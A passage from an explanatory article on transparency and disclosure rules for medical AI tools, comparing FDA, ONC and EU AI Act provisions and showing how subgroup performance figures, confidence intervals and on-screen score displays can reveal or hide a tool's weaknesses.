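| FDA guidance on exempt software | Final, not binding | Relevant facts about the patient, including missing data | Yes | Yes, including untested groups |
| FDA draft on AI devices | Draft in July 2026 | Not in force | Not in force | Not in force |
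| ONC model card | In force until 28 December | Not its purpose | Yes | Training and test data, use of demographic data |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Apply to devices from 2 August 2028 | Where applicable | Yes | When appropriate |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Annex III uses only | Yes, for the person affected | No | No |
| Joint principles of 2021 and 2024 | Voluntary | Logic, when available | Yes | Yes |

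Performance by patient group can reveal faults that an explanation hides. A tool that gives a high pneumonia score to everyone aged 80 or over, like one of the models in the biased-model trial, has a specificity of zero in that group because it never clears anyone in it. If a tenth of the patients without pneumonia are 80 or over, and the tool correctly clears 90% of the younger ones, its overall specificity is 81%. That figure might look acceptable on its own, but a table by age would show the problem.

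Such a table helps only if the maker chooses the right groups and each group is large enough. A breakdown by age and sex would not reveal that a model reacts to a software filter. If a tool detects 18 of 20 cancers in one group, its sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% interval runs from 68% to 99%. Readers can't judge that uncertainty if the maker publishes the 90% without the number of cancers.

### From the documents to the screen

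The commercial chest-radiograph tool that Hong and colleagues tested hides any score below 15% by default, and the percentage it shows is not a true probability of disease. A radiologist needs both facts to interpret the display but couldn't work out either from one patient's result, and so could miss them if they appear only in the documents.

No heatmap would solve this problem, but a short note beside the image could state both facts. Such a note would fit the FDA's principle of putting the most decision-relevant information first better than a long manual would, although the guidance containing that principle does not govern image tools.

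Public performance claims can be just as hard to interpret. Skin Analytics advertises 99.8% accuracy for DERM, its autonomous skin-cancer tool, but readers can't tell from that figure how many cancers the tool misses. The sensitivities on the company's poster are more useful.

These two products are examples of what a number on a screen or in an advertisement can leave out. Finding out how common such omissions are would take a systematic count across the public documents of many products. A hospital choosing a tool can ask the maker for the missing information: how many patients with the disease were in each group tested, how many of them the tool missed, and what a clinician sees when the score falls just below the cut-off.
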